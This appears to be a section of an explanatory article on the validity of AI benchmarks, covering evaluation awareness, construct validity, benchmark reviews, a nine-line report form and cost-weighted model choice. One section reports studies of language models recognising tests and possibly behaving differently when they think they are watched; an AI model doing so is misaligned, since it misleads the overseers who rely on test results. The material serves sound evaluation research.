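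The limit applies only to uses like those in the test. A thousand short conversations in English can't establish a limit on failures in Swahili, in conversations that last for hours, or in work where an agent can send emails and delete files. Testing more short English conversations would lower the figure in the table but provide no information about these other uses.

### Models that recognise a test

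A language model may detect that it is being tested, which is a difference from real use that testers easily overlook. Test prompts are often tidier than real requests, involve invented companies or have a single checkable answer. If a model behaves differently when it detects these signs, its test results no longer predict its behaviour in use. It might behave better than usual, or take risks because it has inferred that its simulated actions have no real consequences.

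Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, here the chance that a random test gets a higher score than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest was the best at recognising tests.

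Part of this success may come from differences that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would reach an AUC of 0.60. Among real transcripts, 11% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the replies, and every model scored transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The researchers partly corrected for this.

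The experiment measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two findings on unprompted recognition. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one type of evaluation. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Recognition may be more common than these rates suggest, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Other researchers have changed models' behaviour in safety tests by suppressing or strengthening the internal signals linked to recognition, which suggests that recognition can affect the results.

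Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on 1% of the prompts it takes for real use. Its failure rate will be 0.2% in the test and 1% in real use, if it never mistakes real use for a test. A test with 1,000 prompts would show no failures about 14% of the time. The tester would then calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, less than a third of the true rate in real use. Running more prompts of the same kind would not correct the error.

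Testers can reduce this problem by building prompts from real conversations, with the users' permission. They can also measure how recognisable their own test is by using the software that Li and colleagues published, which works with any benchmark in a widely used format. If a model fails more often on the prompts it rates as most like real use, its average score on the whole test probably overstates how well it will do in real use.

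## Stating what the evidence supports

The people who run a test know what it included and left out, but most readers see only the score, and some will rely on the model because of it. A report can state which conclusions the test supports, but its writer first needs to understand how people can draw wrong conclusions from a score.

### Internal, external and construct validity

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 surveys of evaluation problems in machine learning and divides the problems into failures of internal and external validity. A comparison is internally valid if the reported difference is real and has the stated cause. It is externally valid if the result also holds elsewhere, for example on other datasets.

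The comparison of PPO with TRPO, two methods for training software agents by trial and error, shows how internal validity can fail. PPO, the newer method, did better, but its code contained small refinements, such as a different scaling of the rewards. In later experiments, these refinements improved results more than the change of method did. PPO still did better when both methods had the refinements, but the original comparison overstated the method's contribution.

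The result of a sound comparison may not hold on other data. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the chest X-rays in CheXpert, although rankings of network designs have carried over to other collections of everyday photographs.

A test can also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is named for. BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, followed by the question of who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and both count as the same error in the accuracy score.

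Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such problems by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they could use. Two benchmarks should rank the models similarly if they measure the same thing (convergent validity) and less similarly if they measure different things (discriminant validity).

BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Its average correlation with the reasoning tests was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer whose new model scores better on BBQ may therefore have improved its reasoning without making it less biased. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, grading by a language model was a better predictor of similar rankings than a shared subject was.

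These correlations don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability. Some tests did measure different things, as intended. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model refuses harmless requests.

### Claims of general ability

Claims about broader abilities are harder to test. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks presented as tests of general ability cover only a limited part of it. They named their paper after a children's book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold odd collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

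One of their examples is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its creators collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then removed many for practical reasons such as licensing and complicated formats. The remaining tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. In 2021, after a model scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, Microsoft nevertheless called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

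ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the pictures in the 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Adding pictures from China and India would make it more representative, but Raji and colleagues doubt that any dataset could justify such a general claim.

A finite test can represent a much larger set of tasks if it is a random sample of them. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so testers can't sample them randomly, and adding more tasks chosen for convenience doesn't fix this. The lack of a random sample matters less when comparing models. If one model beats another on 40 varied benchmarks, it will probably do better on most similar tasks too, even if neither has "general understanding".

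Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### The assumptions behind each claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a more general way to check whether a claim goes too far. A measurement $M$ supports a conclusion $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$:

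$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

They set out assumptions that are enough to support five types of claim. The examples here use a model that scores 90% on animal pictures.

| Type of claim | Example | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It will get about 90% of similar pictures right | The test items are independent of the model, come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
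| Extrapolation | It will get about 90% on other collections | Performance is stable across related problems and data; the score is informative about other relevant measures |
| Conceptualization | It is 90% accurate at recognising animals | The test captures the task, the data represent the classes, and the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The tested models are varied, the data are plentiful, and someone has measured the relevant features |
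| Decision | A wildlife park should use it | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across subgroups, and has no harmful wider effects |

A broad claim usually depends on the assumptions in several rows. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such an argument to a bridge, which can fail if one span collapses. They recommend stating the intended claim, listing its assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each, and narrowing the claim to fit that evidence. The narrower claim goes through the same steps again.

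In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a 15-year survey of American families to predict six outcomes for teenagers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for job loss. These low scores do not establish that nobody can predict how people's lives will turn out.

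The models were varied enough, but other assumptions were doubtful. The survey had 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, so there may have been too little data to learn from. In later interviews with 40 of the children and their families, researchers found influences the survey had missed. One girl got better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that predictions from the kind of data usually available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

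### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often the creators of language-model benchmarks provide this kind of support. The study started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

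The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper. The questions covered what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers, and what its creators claimed. The main findings include the following:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
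- 12.3% took their items only from data that happened to be easily available.
- 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Data chosen for convenience can limit a test in ways nobody intended. Bean and colleagues mention a maths exam that students take without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on that exam would be poor evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

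*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the 16% figure does not mean the other comparisons were wrong. A ten-point gap on 1,000 items is real even if no one calculated an error bar, but without one, readers have to work out for themselves whether a smaller gap could be due to chance.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it describes the papers that introduced benchmarks, not how others later used them.

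*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

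### A short report form

Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for people who build benchmarks, and Reuel and colleagues' system automatically gathers published information about each score. Someone reporting on a single model can start with a shorter, nine-line form. The form begins with the claim because recent work on validity, including *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), starts from the premise that stronger claims need more evidence.

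Here is the form for Model B from the animal-picture example. The model classifies pictures by their background, but its developer doesn't know that yet. Two entries add details to the example: the developer trained only one copy of the model and saved its answers.

| Line | Entry for Model B | What the developer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It recognises animals in photographs | Nothing yet; this is the claim to test |
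| Population | Photographs from the same collection as the training data, 95% with usual backgrounds | At most, it recognises animals in photographs from this collection |
| Score with interval | 900 of 1,000 right: 90.0% (88.1% to 91.9%) | It labels about 88% to 92% of such photographs correctly |
| Subgroup results | Usual background: 900 of 950, or 94.7% (93.3% to 96.2%). Unusual background: 0 of 50 (probably below 6%) | It does well on usual backgrounds and fails on nearly all others |
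| Variation between training runs | One copy trained; variation unknown | This holds for this copy, not for the training method |
| Out-of-domain results by type of shift | More unusual backgrounds: not tested, but 47.4% expected if they make up half the pictures. New cameras or countries: not tested | This holds only for this collection, and the 90% only for its present mix of backgrounds |
| Suspected rule | It goes by the background; suspected from the subgroup results | It labels pictures correctly, but perhaps without recognising the animals |
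| Item-level data | All answers saved. In 47 of the 50 failures on unusual backgrounds, it named an animal common in that setting | It probably names the animal that usually appears in such a setting |
| Not tested | Edited backgrounds, drawings, infrared pictures, pictures with no animal | Nothing about any of these |

The developer began with the claim "it recognises animals in photographs". The form supports a much narrower claim, that this copy correctly labels about 93% to 96% of photographs from this collection when the background is usual and almost none when the background is unusual, probably because it relies on the background.

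For Model A, the first three entries would be identical. The subgroup results would be the first to differ, with 45 of the 50 unusual pictures right.

The saved answers support the suspected rule because they show which mistakes the model made. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues more generally that the lack of such data worsens benchmarks' existing weaknesses. If the developer can't publish the pictures, a table of each picture's subgroup, correct answer and model answer would still let others repeat most of the analysis.

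The form still allows broader claims when the evidence supports them. If Model A also got about 90% right on photographs from three other countries, its developer could extend the claim to those countries. An entry such as "not tested" is also acceptable. It takes a few seconds to write, and a reader interested in infrared pictures will learn from it that someone still has to test the model on them.

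### When one number is enough

A buyer choosing between two models often needs a single number to rank them, and nine lines of evidence don't provide one. That number should reflect the consequences of the decision, which aggregate accuracy does only under certain conditions.

Suppose subgroup $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the inputs in actual use, the model's accuracy there is $a_g$, and an error costs $c_g$ on average. The expected cost per use is

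$$\sum_g q_g\,c_g\,(1-a_g)$$

If every error does the same amount of harm $c$, and the mix of inputs in use matches the test set, the expected harm per input is $c \times (1-\text{accuracy})$, so the model with the higher accuracy is expected to do less harm. This conclusion also requires that the accuracies stay the same in use and that the test sample is large enough to show that the difference isn't due to chance.

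A mail-sorting centre could meet these conditions. Suppose two digit readers correctly read 99.2% and 98.9% of 200,000 randomly chosen envelopes, the mail changes little from month to month, and every misread envelope costs the same to re-sort. The gap of 0.3 percentage points is nearly ten standard errors. On a million envelopes, the better reader would make about 3,000 fewer mistakes, and the centre can choose it without looking at subgroups.

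Equal costs are often the least realistic assumption. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observes that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone who plans to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. The kind of error matters as well. Suppose two models each classify 500 poisonous and 500 edible mushrooms:

| | Poisonous mushrooms called edible | Edible mushrooms called poisonous | Accuracy |
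|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Model F | 0 | 50 | 95% |

Model E is more accurate, but Model F is the better choice if eating a poisonous mushroom is more than five times as bad as throwing away an edible one. This decision doesn't require knowing exactly how much worse a poisoning is. When it is uncertain how bad each error is, it often helps to calculate the ratio at which the choice would change and judge whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower.

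Weighting errors by how serious they are also distinguishes Models A and B. Each makes 100 errors on the 1,000 test pictures. If errors on unusual backgrounds count twice as much as the others, Model A's weighted total is 105 and Model B's is 150. This calculation assumes that someone knows how much each kind of error should count and how common each kind of input is. It also assumes that a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another, which is hard to defend if the same patients always bear the losses.

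Worst-group accuracy avoids that trade-off and doesn't require knowing each group's share of the inputs. It is a better guide when the mix of inputs is unknown, when someone may deliberately choose inputs the model gets wrong, or when every group is entitled to a minimum standard. Relying on it means assuming that the list of groups includes the important ones, that each has enough test items, and that errors are about equally serious in all of them.

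Choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy can, however, greatly increase the total number of errors. For example, one model might have 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 80% on a rare kind that makes up one in 1,000, while an alternative has 85% on both. The alternative has better worst-group accuracy, but it would make about 140 more errors per 1,000 uses and prevent only one error on the rare kind per 20,000 uses. That could be worthwhile if errors on the rare kind are fatal and the others are trivial, but then the decision again depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

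A common-sense compromise is to set a minimum accuracy for each group, reject any model that falls below it, and choose among the rest by expected cost. Model B would fail with almost any minimum. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and that choice depends on how much harm to a small group is acceptable, which test results can't determine.

None of these figures measures the wider effects of using a model. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite standardised school tests, which can change what teachers teach. Similarly, a hospital might choose the best X-ray model and later find that its doctors check scans less carefully because they rely on it. The hospital would have to measure the accuracy of the doctors and the model working together, which may be lower than a test of the model alone would suggest.

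Developers should publish the subgroup results next to whichever figure they choose, along with the shares and costs used to calculate it. A buyer with different inputs or costs could then recalculate the figure for their own use.
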